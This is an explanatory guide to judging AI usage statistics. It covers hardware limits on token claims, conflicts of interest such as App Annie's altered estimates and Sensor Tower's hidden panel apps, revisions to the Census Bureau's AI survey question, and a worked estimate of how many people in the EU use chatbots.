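Hardware capacity is a good check on whether a usage claim is too high. Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, which Epoch AI converts to about 130 million output tokens a second. The GB200 and GB300 chips alone could have produced at least 500 million a second, so the claim is physically plausible. The limit depends on the model's size, since a smaller model can produce many more tokens on the same chips.

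As with web panels, growth is easier to estimate than the level. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Its computing power grew faster because newer chips do more with each watt, and Epoch AI estimates that it increased about 17-fold over the two years. OpenAI's weekly users grew only about ninefold between November 2023 and February 2026, so growth in computing shouldn't be read as growth in users.

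Satellite images are best at showing where a data centre is. An electricity planner can also use them to estimate how much power it could draw and to see whether construction has stopped, but they don't show how much power it actually draws. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, and outsiders will have to rely on such rules of thumb unless operators are required to report their electricity use.

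The purpose of the computing is the hardest thing to infer. The same chips can train a model, answer schoolchildren's questions or write software, so a chip count can't show whether a developer has trained a model large enough to cross the EU AI Act's computing threshold. It may not show which company is using the chips either. xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, a switch that would not have required any change to the roof.

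## Finding out who gains from a figure

If a source gains from a figure, that is a reason to check the figure, but it doesn't prove that the figure is wrong or reliably show which way it errs. For example, OpenAI stood to gain by making Anthropic look small when it told its investors how much computing capacity Anthropic had. That might suggest the true figure was higher, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending suggests it was lower.

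### What each party wants

An AI company can gain from reporting a large user number to investors and advertisers and a small one to regulators, as OpenAI could in 2026. Telegram's reported EU number drew suspicion because it fell just short of the DSA's threshold. Both numbers can be correct. If a chatbot has 52 million EU accounts that belong to 43 million people, its operator can report the accounts to advertisers and the people to the European Commission.

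A firm that sells estimates seldom cares whether a particular app looks big or small. It needs buyers to believe its numbers and to find one for every app they might look up, even an app that only ten members of its panel use. Some of the companies it measures are also its customers. App Annie, for example, sold subscriptions both to trading firms and to companies that make apps. When a large customer complains about its own estimate, the firm has a commercial reason to listen.

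A high count of child users helps a campaign group that wants stricter rules for children's chatbots, while an industry association that opposes the rules benefits from a low one. An agency asking a parliament for staff or new powers has a better case if the technology is spreading fast, though an agency that has done little about it may prefer a modest number.

Governments also like to show progress. According to Chinese government figures that Luong cites, token use rose from 100 billion a day in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion a day in late 2025. This 300-fold rise suits a state promoting AI across its economy. Luong accepts the figures as evidence of growth but notes that some applications need far more tokens than others, and that the figures aren't comparable with American data.

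### App Annie's altered estimates

The best-documented case of an interest shaping app estimates involves App Annie. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in an order, *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021). The company and Schmitt, its co-founder and former chief executive, settled without admitting or denying the findings.

App Annie had two products. Companies used Connect, which was free, to follow their own apps' downloads, revenue and usage, and in return gave App Annie their app store login details. Intelligence, a paid subscription to estimates for other companies' apps, brought in substantially all of App Annie's revenue. More than 100 trading firms subscribed to it. Schmitt had the company charge them more than other customers because he knew what the estimates were worth to them, and staff suggested ways to trade on the estimates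 before earnings announcements.

Connect's users gave App Annie confidential figures, some of which could move a share price. The company promised in its terms of service to use the data only in "aggregated pools of information", so that nobody could identify a particular company's numbers. It trained staff to tell clients that their data would be aggregated and anonymised before it went into a statistical model.

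Trading firms heard the same account, along with a promise that public companies' data didn't go into the model at all. The promise mattered because trading on a company's confidential information can be illegal. It was false for most of the time between late 2014 and mid-2018. Schmitt had agreed to a policy of excluding some of the data, but nobody wrote it down until April 2017. The written version excluded only the revenue data of public companies that earned more than 5% of their revenue through apps. Public companies' download and usage data still went in.

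App Annie also broke its promise to Connect's users after the model had produced its estimates. From 2014 at the latest, engineers in Beijing known as the Delivery Team looked up the true figures for Connect users' apps and moved the estimates closer to them by hand. They worked on the apps that interested the highest-paying subscribers, and on estimates that subscribers had complained about. No data scientist trained or supervised them, and they kept no record of what they changed.

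Complaints continued, and by 2016 subscribers were leaving for competitors. The chief data scientist proposed an overhaul of the model. Schmitt rejected it as too slow and expensive for a modest improvement, and in October 2016 he approved an automatic step called "error-halving" instead. Software compared the estimate for each Connect user's app with the true figure. If the gap was larger than a set percentage, it cut the gap in half:

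published estimate = model estimate + ½ × (true figure − model estimate)

If the model estimated that an app had 1 million downloads and the true number was 2 million, subscribers saw 1.5 million. The chief data scientist refused to help because he thought the company should improve its estimates only by improving the model. The Delivery Team introduced this adjustment gradually between March and June 2017 so that subscribers wouldn't notice.

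The alterations made the product more valuable because accuracy was App Annie's main advantage over its competitors. It told prospective subscribers that 80% to 90% of its estimates for top-ranked apps were within 20% of the actual numbers. Better estimates kept existing subscribers and attracted new ones.

App Annie stopped the alterations in June 2018, after learning of the SEC's investigation, and its board replaced Schmitt as chief executive. In the settlement, the company agreed to pay $10 million and Schmitt $300,000, and he accepted a three-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC announced the case as its first securities fraud action against a seller of "alternative data", meaning information about companies that doesn't come from their accounts or other traditional sources. Commissioner Hester Peirce thought the case stretched the law. The law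 covers fraud connected with trading in securities, and App Annie had sold only estimates (Securities Enforcement & Litigation Insider, *SEC Reaches Settlement with App Annie*). The company said that it had new executives and new procedures to keep public companies' confidential data out of its estimates (Tech Newsday, *SEC Fines App Annie For Lying To Customers*). It renamed itself data.ai, and Sensor Tower bought it in 2024.

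This fraud made the figures more accurate. A buyer who compared App Annie's estimates with numbers that companies later published would have found the estimates very good. But accuracy of this kind doesn't carry over to other apps. Suppose a model is off by 40% on each of 100 apps, and the makers of 50 of them use Connect. If the firm uses Connect's data to halve the error on those 50, it is off by 20% on them and still off by 40% on the rest. If it then tests itself against Connect's data, as App Annie did, it finds an error of only 20%. Someone looking up a chatbot whose maker shares nothing would still get an estimate that is 40% off.

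A good record of past accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless the firm can show that it made its estimates without seeing the answers. An agency that relied on an altered figure also could not explain where the number came from, even if it was right.

### How Sensor Tower gathered its panel data

In March 2020 BuzzFeed News reported that Sensor Tower had been collecting data through phone apps without telling users that it owned the apps or that they supplied data to its products. Since 2015 it had owned at least 20 of these apps, including ad blockers and VPNs, which had more than 35 million downloads.

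Once installed, Sensor Tower's apps prompted users to add a root certificate, which gives its issuer access to all the traffic passing through the phone. Apple and Google restrict these certificates because of the risk, but the apps avoided the restriction by sending users to an outside website to install one. Luna VPN, for example, offered to block YouTube ads if users added another Sensor Tower product, which then led them to install the certificate.

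Randy Nelson, the firm's head of mobile insights, replied that it had kept its ownership of the apps quiet for competitive reasons. He said the apps collected only anonymised usage data, with no passwords or usernames, and that the vast majority were no longer active. BuzzFeed News didn't present evidence that the firm had collected more than that. But Apple had already removed a dozen of the apps for breaking its rules, and after reporters got in touch, Apple and Google each removed one more.

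These findings bear on accuracy as well as privacy. The panel isn't a random sample, so buyers need to know how its members differ from other phone owners. That is harder to study when a firm hides how it recruits them. When an app store bans an app that feeds the panel, the panel loses a source of new members, and an estimate can change even if nobody's habits have.

The report is more than six years old, so a ministry that buys Sensor Tower's data should ask which apps supply the panel now and what those apps tell their users. The firm has a commercial reason to keep the list of apps short and private, since competitors could copy it, but a public body can offer to read it in confidence.

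### The claim that 80% of start-ups use Chinese models

In August 2025 *The Economist* quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), on the spread of Chinese AI among start-ups: "I'd say 80% chance [they are] using a Chinese open-source model." Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, cited the remark in *On China's open source AI trajectory*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, to support his view that most American start-ups begin with Chinese models. He took "they" to mean the companies in Casado's portfolio.

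Casado later corrected this reading. According to CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*, he said 20% to 30% of new start-ups applying to a16z ran open-source models, and 80% of those used Chinese ones. That is 16% to 24% of applicants.

The uncorrected version kept circulating. In March 2026 Luong, writing for the commission that advises Congress on China, reported a "rough estimate" that 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models, citing only *The Economist*. AI Productivity's article on the paper, *80% of US AI Startups Now Use Chinese Open-Source Models, Congress Warned*, kept the hedge in its text but dropped it from the headline, and credited the number to the commission. According to the paper's disclaimer, publication doesn't imply that the commission endorses it.

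| Version | Group that the 80% describes | Users of Chinese models per 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Casado's correction | Applicants to a16z that run open-source models | 160 to 240 of all applicants |
| Interconnects | Companies in a16z's portfolio | 800 |
| Luong | US start-ups | 800 |
| AI Productivity | US AI start-ups | 800 |

By the time an investor's offhand guess reached Congress as a warning, it had grown to three to five times its original size. Anyone could have caught the change by asking what the 80% was a share of.

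Casado has an interest in the subject. Interconnects describes him as a vocal advocate of investment in American open models, and a high Chinese share strengthens that case. In the introduction to a January 2026 interview, *From Code Search to AI Agents*, his firm, a16z, also blames "regulatory fear" for the decline of open-source AI development in the United States. But Casado made the correction himself, and it weakened the argument he favours.

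Even the corrected figure is one investor's impression of the companies that approached his firm, with no published count to support it. It is still plausible that most American start-ups that used open models in 2025 chose Chinese ones, given how far Alibaba's Qwen models lead in downloads. It is much less certain how many start-ups used open models at all.

Congress has since looked for better evidence. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of the use is hard to track. The committees got documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These are firmer sources than a quotation because the companies know which models they run. But the committees approached at least Airbnb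 and Anysphere because of their reported use of Chinese models, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of American companies do the same.

The committee chairmen want restrictions, and estimates of wide, hidden use help their case. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they recommend an "AI bill of materials". This could improve the figures by letting an agency count companies instead of relying on investors' impressions.

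### OpenRouter's token shares

OpenRouter passes users' requests on to AI models, so it can count the tokens without asking anyone which models they use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from its records. The share going to Chinese open models rose from as low as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year.

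Aubakirova and colleagues work for OpenRouter and a16z, and a16z invested in OpenRouter's seed round and the round after it. OpenRouter gains from evidence that developers like to combine many models, because that is the service it sells. The counts are probably sound, but the researchers also call the platform a "representative" view of how people use language models, and that generalization is doubtful.

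A company with an Anthropic contract has little reason to send requests for Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, but a developer who wants to try a new Chinese model may well use it. Suppose a company sends 95% of its tokens straight to Anthropic and 5% through OpenRouter, and 60% of its OpenRouter tokens go to Chinese models. Chinese models then account for 60% of the company's tokens in OpenRouter's records, but only 3% of all its tokens.

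OpenRouter is also small. Its reported volume had reached 25 trillion tokens a week by May 2026 (OpenRouter, 2026). Google's reported 1.2 billion tokens a second comes to about 726 trillion a week, roughly 29 times as much.

News coverage and official letters soon presented OpenRouter's peak share for Chinese models as a worldwide share. ARY News did so in its headline, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees wrote to Anysphere that Chinese models had "reportedly" gone from 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% a year later, as quoted in House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The announcement gives no source for these numbers, but they probably come from OpenRouter, whose figures closely match.

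The true worldwide share could still be large. If the Chinese government's figure of 30 trillion tokens a day is right, use inside China alone is more than eight times OpenRouter's entire volume. But that use doesn't pass through OpenRouter, so the study can't confirm the chairmen's figure.

By July 2026, Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter, up from less than 10% a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg and GuruFocus. This is good evidence of a shift among the companies that use the platform.

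Counting usage in tokens exaggerates the shift toward cheaper models. In January 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, according to Luong. A company that spent the same amount on each would buy 80% of its tokens from Moonshot. Someone studying dependence on Chinese models might want the token share, but the share of spending is better for questions about revenue.

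### Usage research by AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish research on how people use AI, and policymakers quote it because few other sources are as detailed. OpenAI's Signals data come from ChatGPT messages, and Anthropic's Economic Index comes mainly from conversations with Claude. Microsoft's adoption reports scale up usage data from its own products to estimate the share of each country's population that uses AI.

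All three companies sell AI, so they gain if it looks popular and useful, and if it seems to help workers more than it replaces them. The Economic Index separates conversations in which Claude does a whole task from those in which it assists a person. Anthropic itself defined the two categories, and slightly different definitions would change the split.

Outsiders can read the definitions used in this research, check whether they changed between editions, and compare the results with surveys. Anthropic also releases data files that other researchers can reanalyse. But outsiders can't read the conversations, for good privacy reasons, so they can't draw their own sample or find out which results a company chose not to publish.

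They also can't check how well the software sorts messages into categories. Suppose 30% of messages really concern work. If the software recognises 90% of those and wrongly labels 10% of the others as work, the published figure is:

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%

A reader needs both error rates to work back from 34% to 30%. If the software improves by the next edition, work use will appear to fall.

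The OpenRouter study is a useful example of how a company can disclose enough for readers to see where its analysis is likely to be weak, even though outsiders cannot rerun it. Aubakirova and colleagues explain that OpenRouter classifies about 0.25% of prompts, that the software processes no more than the first 1,000 characters, and that customers get a discount for agreeing to share data. Companies with strict secrecy rules are therefore probably missing from the task figures. The study also assigns customers to countries by billing address, so a multinational's use may all appear in one place.

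Microsoft's reports are unusual because they also estimate the use of competitors' services. For those estimates, Microsoft is a third party with a product to sell, so they need the same checks as Similarweb's. Its data are probably weakest where few people use Microsoft's software, and Luong notes that they lack coverage of China.

A company's own research sometimes contains the best evidence against its headline figure. The footnote that started the December 2026 dispute over ChatGPT's user count came from a study that OpenAI's researchers helped write. Publishing a detailed method lets critics check a company's figures, so it is a reason to trust the source somewhat more, even when the method reveals a flaw.

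### Disclosures to ask for

Most of these questions take an email to answer. They apply to campaigners and government offices as much as to companies.

1. Who paid for the figure, and who owns or invests in the organisation that produced it? Ask also what it sells to the companies it measures.
2. Does anyone change estimates after the model has run? If so, ask who does it, with what data, and for which apps or websites.
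3. How accurate are the estimates for companies that don't share their data? Ask for this separately from the overall accuracy, with tests in which the firm didn't have the true figure beforehand.
4. Which apps, browser extensions and partners supply the panel, and what do they tell their users?
5. What is a percentage a percentage of, and how many cases did somebody count? If the answer is an impression, write "impression" next to the number.
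6. Has the organisation given another audience a different figure for the same service? Ask for both definitions.
7. For research on messages, how did the company choose the sample, and how often does its software put a message in the wrong category?
8. Can the organisation send its written rules on confidential data, with the date they took effect? App Annie was assuring customers that it had such a policy more than two years before anyone there wrote one down.

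## Looking up how earlier figures were revised

A revision is a later change to a published figure or to the method behind it. App Annie hid its changes from customers, but most providers revise their figures for good reasons. Even an honest revision can mislead someone who compares an old number with a new one.

### Three kinds of revision

Sometimes a provider gets new data for an old period. The US government publishes its estimate of each quarter's economic growth three times, roughly one, two and three months after the quarter ends, because more complete records arrive each time. Epoch AI's totals for past years also change when it finds data centres it had missed. The latest version is normally the best to use.

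A provider may instead apply a new method to the whole series. Every figure then changes, and the new figures are comparable with each other but not with copies saved before the revision. For example, comparing the World Bank researchers' two papers makes it look as if ChatGPT lost a fifth of its users in a month, probably mainly because the second paper relies on a newer Semrush algorithm.

Revisions are hardest to handle when the question or definition has changed. A company with good logs can sometimes recount earlier months under its new definition, but survey researchers can't, because they didn't ask the new question at the time. Their figures from before and after the change are then two separate series, even though they have the same name.

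### The estimate of 100 million ChatGPT users

Some well-known estimates are never revised. On 1 February 2023 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after its launch. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported that UBS cited Similarweb data showing about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level.

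Reuters didn't explain how UBS got from a daily figure to a monthly one, but the two figures imply how often people came back:

13 million a day × 31 days ÷ 100 million users ≈ 4 days per user

If each person visited on six days, the same traffic would mean 67 million users, and if each visited on three days, it would mean 134 million. The estimate was reasonable for its time because ChatGPT had no phone app yet, so a web panel could in principle cover nearly all its use. But the service had more than doubled in a month, and services growing that fast are the hardest to measure with a panel.

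Others soon became less cautious. The next day Fortune (2023) credited UBS but wrote that "more than 100 million" monthly users had tried ChatGPT. Less than two weeks after the UBS note, ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank on technology policy, kept the word "likely" for the monthly figure but stated 13 million daily users as a current fact. The daily figure probably also reached an official document, because SemiAnalysis assumed the same number in the calculation behind the energy figure in the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2024*. A reader of the agency's report would have to go back through a journal commentary and a newsletter to find the number of users.

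In November 2023, at its first developer conference, OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users. People often confuse this figure with the January estimate, but it doesn't confirm that estimate because it counts weekly rather than monthly users and came nine months after UBS made the estimate. The earlier number is safest to cite as an estimate that UBS made in February 2023 from web-traffic data. It isn't useful for judging ChatGPT's size today.

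### How the Census Bureau changed its AI question

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. The Bureau divides them into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, so each business gets the survey every twelve weeks for a year. From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". On 17 November 2025, it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used AI only to write its advertisements should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

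The share of businesses using AI was 10% in September 2025 and 17.3% in November, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, another think tank. Hardly any of that rise was growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve economist, found that the rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or about 0.3 points a month. At that pace, two more months would account for less than one of the 7.3 points. With the wording unchanged, the rate then took eleven months to rise another 7.3 points, from 17.3% to 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page that tracks the Bureau's data.

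Multiplying the old figures by 1.73 doesn't reliably join the two series, because the new wording affected some kinds of business more than others. Allen found that the jump ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing. Manufacturing's old rate was about 4.7%. Multiplying it by 1.73 gives 8.2%, but the rate under the new question was about 12.2%.

Borrowing a factor from another survey works no better. In European data, firms were on average five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as for production. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis applied that ratio to a US production rate of about 7% in early 2025 and projected that a broader question would show 34%. When the Census Bureau asked one, the result was 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The economists suggest that the European survey finds more use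 because it asks about eight specific technologies. They also note that several early papers took the low US rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, when the rates were low mainly because the question was narrow.

The change also interrupted a trend that people were watching. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart, based on the Bureau's data, that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. Two months later the Bureau dropped the old question. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart and found that the rate for companies with at least 250 employees went from about 12% under the old wording to about 30% in February 2026 and about 40% in October. Only the rise from 30% to 40% is certainly growth, and nobody can now tell whether the earlier dip was real.

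The Bureau did tell users, though not very prominently. It asked for public comments on proposed changes to the survey until February 2025, according to The Census Project's *Proposed Revisions to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BOTS)* (2024). It announced the new core wording on 3 December 2025, according to Willison, more than two weeks after it started using it. The next day it released the first results with a notice, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025), that didn't mention the break. It published an explanation for general readers in May 2026, in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

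The Bureau's own researchers have made mistakes too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a poster about the new AI data, gives the date of the rewording in its text, but a note under the charts still defines AI use by the old question.

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes a Census economist's view that the change would destroy the ability to track growth since 2023. Ramp, a finance software company that publishes its own index of business AI use, supports the new wording because many uses of AI are in back offices. The new question is better for measuring how many businesses use AI, but the change meant losing two years of trend.

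### The second rewording

In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. Since 19 October the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", with a new list of examples.

The measured rate was 24.6% in the last survey before this change, then 24.2%, then 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November, the latest in Kent Applied's table. The Bureau surveys the same group again after twelve weeks, so the fairest check is to compare each result with the one twelve weeks earlier. On that basis, the two surveys with the new wording were up 2.4 and 2.6 points, and the last three with the old wording were up 3.2, 2.1 and 3.1. The rewording therefore had no obvious effect on the share that answers yes, though a small effect could easily go unnoticed in only two surveys.

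The new name may have affected the share of businesses that don't know whether they use AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9% were unsure, compared with the 10% to 11% that Allen found in late 2025. According to the article, nobody has established a link to the new name. The figures are also about a year apart, and businesses may have become less sure as AI spread into ordinary software.

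Some apparent revisions are only differences in how sources date the same figure. The Bureau gives 19.8% as the national rate "as of May 3, 2026", but Kent Applied gives 19.8% for 19 April and 19.5% for 3 May. The Bureau uses the end of the two weeks in which businesses answered, while Kent Applied probably uses the end of the two weeks the questions covered.

### How an overlap reveals a method change

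In an invented example, a data firm estimates a chatbot's monthly users with one method through March and a new one from April. The new method counts a quarter more users in any given month because it includes people who use the chatbot only at work. The actual number of users is growing by 2% a month.

| Month | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20.0 million | Not calculated |
| February | 20.4 million | 25.5 million |
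| March | 20.8 million | 26.0 million |
| April | Discontinued | 26.5 million |
| May | Discontinued | 27.1 million |

If the firm publishes the old figures up to March and the new ones from April, users appear to jump from 20.8 million to 26.5 million, a rise of 27% in a month. A newspaper might well explain it by whatever the chatbot's maker launched in April. The overlap in February and March separates the two causes:

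apparent growth = real growth × effect of the new method

1.27 ≈ 1.02 × 1.25

The new method gives 1.25 times the old figure in both months, so it's reasonable to multiply January's 20.0 million by 1.25 and extend the new series back to January with an estimate of 25.0 million. One month of overlap wouldn't be enough, because it couldn't show whether the ratio was stable. If the ratio had been 1.25 in February and 1.40 in March, the two methods would be measuring groups that grow at different rates, and no single factor would convert one series to the other.

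The Census series has no overlap, because the new question replaced the old one in the autumn of 2025. The Bureau could have created an overlap by sending each wording to half of the businesses in a single survey. With about 20,000 responses, the survey would have measured a seven-point gap to within about one point, before allowing for its weighting.

### How providers tell their users

Official statistical agencies usually publish on fixed dates, announce changes in method beforehand and give a reason. Some older versions of their figures remain available. ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive, holds economic data as they stood on particular past dates, so a researcher can see the figures a minister had when she made a decision. The Census Bureau's page about the survey gives the date of the October rewording and cites the executive order as the reason.

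Agencies don't always manage this. In 2026 the US Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion", a group of methods that protect privacy by slightly altering the data. The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) reports that professional organisations and participants at a meeting objected that the order bypassed the usual public and expert review. Changing methods like this can shift the figures for small places even if nothing there has changed.

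Commercial firms vary more in how they disclose revisions. Similarweb has explained some of its changes to customers on its website. Appfigures discloses how many major updates it has made, but this helps only customers who can find out when each one took effect. Hugging Face acknowledged the June 2026 drop in its download counts in a forum reply.

Even a well-run firm announces revisions mostly to its subscribers. A ministry that took an estimate from a newspaper is unlikely to hear that the firm has changed it, and the newspaper has little reason to print the new one. The ministry usually can't look up the old version either, because a commercial database shows only the firm's current estimate for a past month.

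### What to write down

Anyone who uses an estimate should therefore keep their own archive. It needs only a few lines for each figure, and the Census Bureau's latest number would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Figure | 25.0% of US employer businesses used AI in the past two weeks |
| Provider | US Census Bureau, Business Trends and Outlook Survey |
| Version | "Super Intelligence" wording, in use since 19 October 2026 |
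| Period | 19 October to 1 November 2026 |
| Retrieved | 5 December 2026, from Kent Applied's page dated 23 November |

The last line matters because the number came second-hand, so an official should download the Bureau's own file before relying on it. Willison saved copies of both the spreadsheet and the questionnaire, which is a good habit because either can change at the same web address. If a licence forbids keeping the data, an official can usually still note the figure and the date.

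For commercial estimates, it helps to record several earlier months along with the one that matters, and to look them all up again shortly before the decision. If only the latest month has changed, the firm has probably received late data. If every month has changed, the firm has probably changed its method, and the whole series needs downloading again. If the earlier months are the same but the newest ones jump, it is worth asking the firm whether it changed a definition and, if so, whether it can supply at least two months calculated under both the old and new definitions.

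If it can't, the chart should have a gap. Poleg's *Firms using AI* plots the Census data this way, with a separate line for each wording and a note that the jump between them isn't growth.

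## Comparing independent sources and stating a range

When several sources give similar figures, their agreement is evidence only if their errors are independent, meaning that whatever makes one figure wrong doesn't also make the others wrong. Statisticians measure the link between errors with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If n estimates each have a typical error of s, the typical error of their average is:

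s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

If three estimates are each typically 30% off, their average is about 17% off when the errors are independent, but still about 28% off when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the second case, the two extra estimates reduce the typical error by only about 2 percentage points.

Figures from different organisations can share a source. UBS's 2023 estimate of 100 million ChatGPT users, the European Commission's first supervision fees and the OECD's 28% rate of chatbot use all draw on Similarweb. If Similarweb's panel has too few people who use chatbots at work, it will distort all three. Checking the OECD's rate against UBS's estimate would therefore not be an independent test.

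Tracing each figure back to its original record, such as a server log, a device's browsing history or a survey answer, helps show whether sources are independent. Two figures based on the same record count as one source. Calibration can also create false agreement. If a data firm adjusts its model until its estimate matches a company's published total, the match doesn't confirm that total.

Sources with separate records can still have the same gap. Microsoft estimates AI use from more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), so its errors should differ from Similarweb's. But Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that Microsoft's measure covers only selected AI websites and apps. The OECD's covers only three websites.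 Neither estimate is evidence about AI built into other software, however closely the two agree. Microsoft also assigns a regional average to some countries where it has too little data, so those countries' figures can't be used to confirm their neighbours'.

### How many people in the EU use AI chatbots

Four sources address this question, each using a different kind of record. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports a survey in which a third of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI tools in the previous three months. The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations* gives the exact share as 32.7%. The survey covers early 2025.

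*ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI declared an average of 159.1 million monthly recipients of ChatGPT search in the EU, about 35% of the EU's 450 million people. The count probably covers the six months to March 2026, since OpenAI's other recent counts end in March or September.

The OECD's 28% is a January 2026 average across the Global Partnership on AI, which includes non-EU countries such as Japan and Singapore, so it is only a stand-in for the EU rate. A ministry doing this calculation should instead use the OECD's interactive chart to average the rates for EU countries, weighted by population, and note that at least five small EU members are missing.

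Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the 25 countries with the highest share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI. Twelve are in the EU, from Ireland at 48.4% to Italy at 30.2%, with a population-weighted average of about 37%. The other fifteen EU countries have about 83 million people and presumably rates below Italy's, since they aren't on the list. If they average 25%, the EU figure is about 35%. If they average 20%, it is 34%, so the assumed rate has little effect on the result.

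The four percentages are therefore 33, 35, 28 and 35, but they are shares of different populations, so they agree less closely than they seem to. The EU has roughly 330 million people aged 16 to 74 and 285 million aged 15 to 64. In numbers of people, the four estimates are 108 million, 159 million, 126 million and 100 million, and the highest is 1.6 times the lowest.

Comparing the figures properly requires a single definition, and a convenient one is people aged 13 or over in the EU who used a standalone AI chatbot at least once in an average month in the first quarter of 2026. Three of the figures already fall in or near that quarter, so only Eurostat's needs a large adjustment for date.

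Eurostat leaves out about 14 million people aged 13 to 15 and 47 million aged 75 or over. If the teenagers use AI at the same rate as 16- to 24-year-olds did (64%), and 3% of the oldest group use it, that adds about 10 million people, for a total of 118 million. The same reasoning adds about 11 million to Microsoft's figure. The oldest group adds little to the total, since only 7% of people aged 65 to 74 used AI.

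The Eurostat figure needs to be adjusted for a year of growth. Microsoft's rate for the "Global North", its group of richer countries, rose by a fifth between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The OECD's rate rose by 56% in the year to January 2026. Applying these increases to Eurostat's 118 million gives a range of 142 million to 184 million. This adjustment makes the survey's result less independent, because it now includes any errors in Microsoft's and the OECD's growth rates.

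OpenAI's declared figures for monthly ChatGPT search users in the EU can't be used to measure growth in chatbot use. They rose from 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 (The Decoder, *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*) to 120.4 million six months later (The News). The number of people using chatbots can't have tripled in that time. ChatGPT probably began searching the web in many more conversations, which added existing users to the count.

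**Definition.** Eurostat counts anyone who used a tool within three months, and Microsoft counts anyone who used one during the quarter. Monthly counts are lower, but no published ratio converts quarterly counts to monthly ones, so the table is based on the assumption that 80% to 95% of a quarter's users are active in an average month. For OpenAI, the assumption is that accounts and cookies outnumber people by 10% to 40%. After that correction, the estimate is raised by up to 25% to include people who use ChatGPT without its search features or use only other chatbots. For the OECD, the assumption is that up to 25% of chatbot users use only an app and never visit the websites.

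| Source | Published figure | In people | Adjusted to the common definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | 32.7% of ages 16 to 74, early 2025 | 108 million | 115 to 175 million |
| OpenAI, via Southern | 159.1 million recipients of ChatGPT search | 159 million at most | 115 to 180 million |
| OECD | 28% of the population, January 2026, not EU only | 126 million | 125 to 170 million |
| Microsoft | About 35% of ages 15 to 64, early 2026 | 100 million | 90 to 105 million |

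The average of the four midpoints is about 135 million people, or 30% of the population. A reasonable range is 100 million to 175 million, which covers nearly all of the adjusted ranges for Eurostat, OpenAI and the OECD but only the top third of Microsoft's. The adjustments are guesses, so this range isn't a 95% interval, and anyone with better guesses should use them instead.

Three of the ranges overlap heavily, and Microsoft's is lower. Growth in usage can't explain the difference, because Eurostat's survey implies that about 37% of people aged 16 to 64 used generative AI in early 2025, already above Microsoft's 35% for a year later. Part of the gap arises because the survey includes image generators such as Midjourney. Microsoft may also miss users when it adjusts for devices that don't run Windows.

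The country figures support that suspicion, or at least show that one of the sources has large errors. Eurostat found that 48% of people in Denmark and 20% in Italy had used generative AI. Microsoft's figures for a year later are 31.2% and 30.2%. Use in Italy could have grown that much, but use in Denmark is very unlikely to have fallen by a third. If Microsoft's estimates are too low for some countries and too high for others, the errors partly cancel in the EU total, so a rough match for the EU doesn't make either source safe to use for Denmark.

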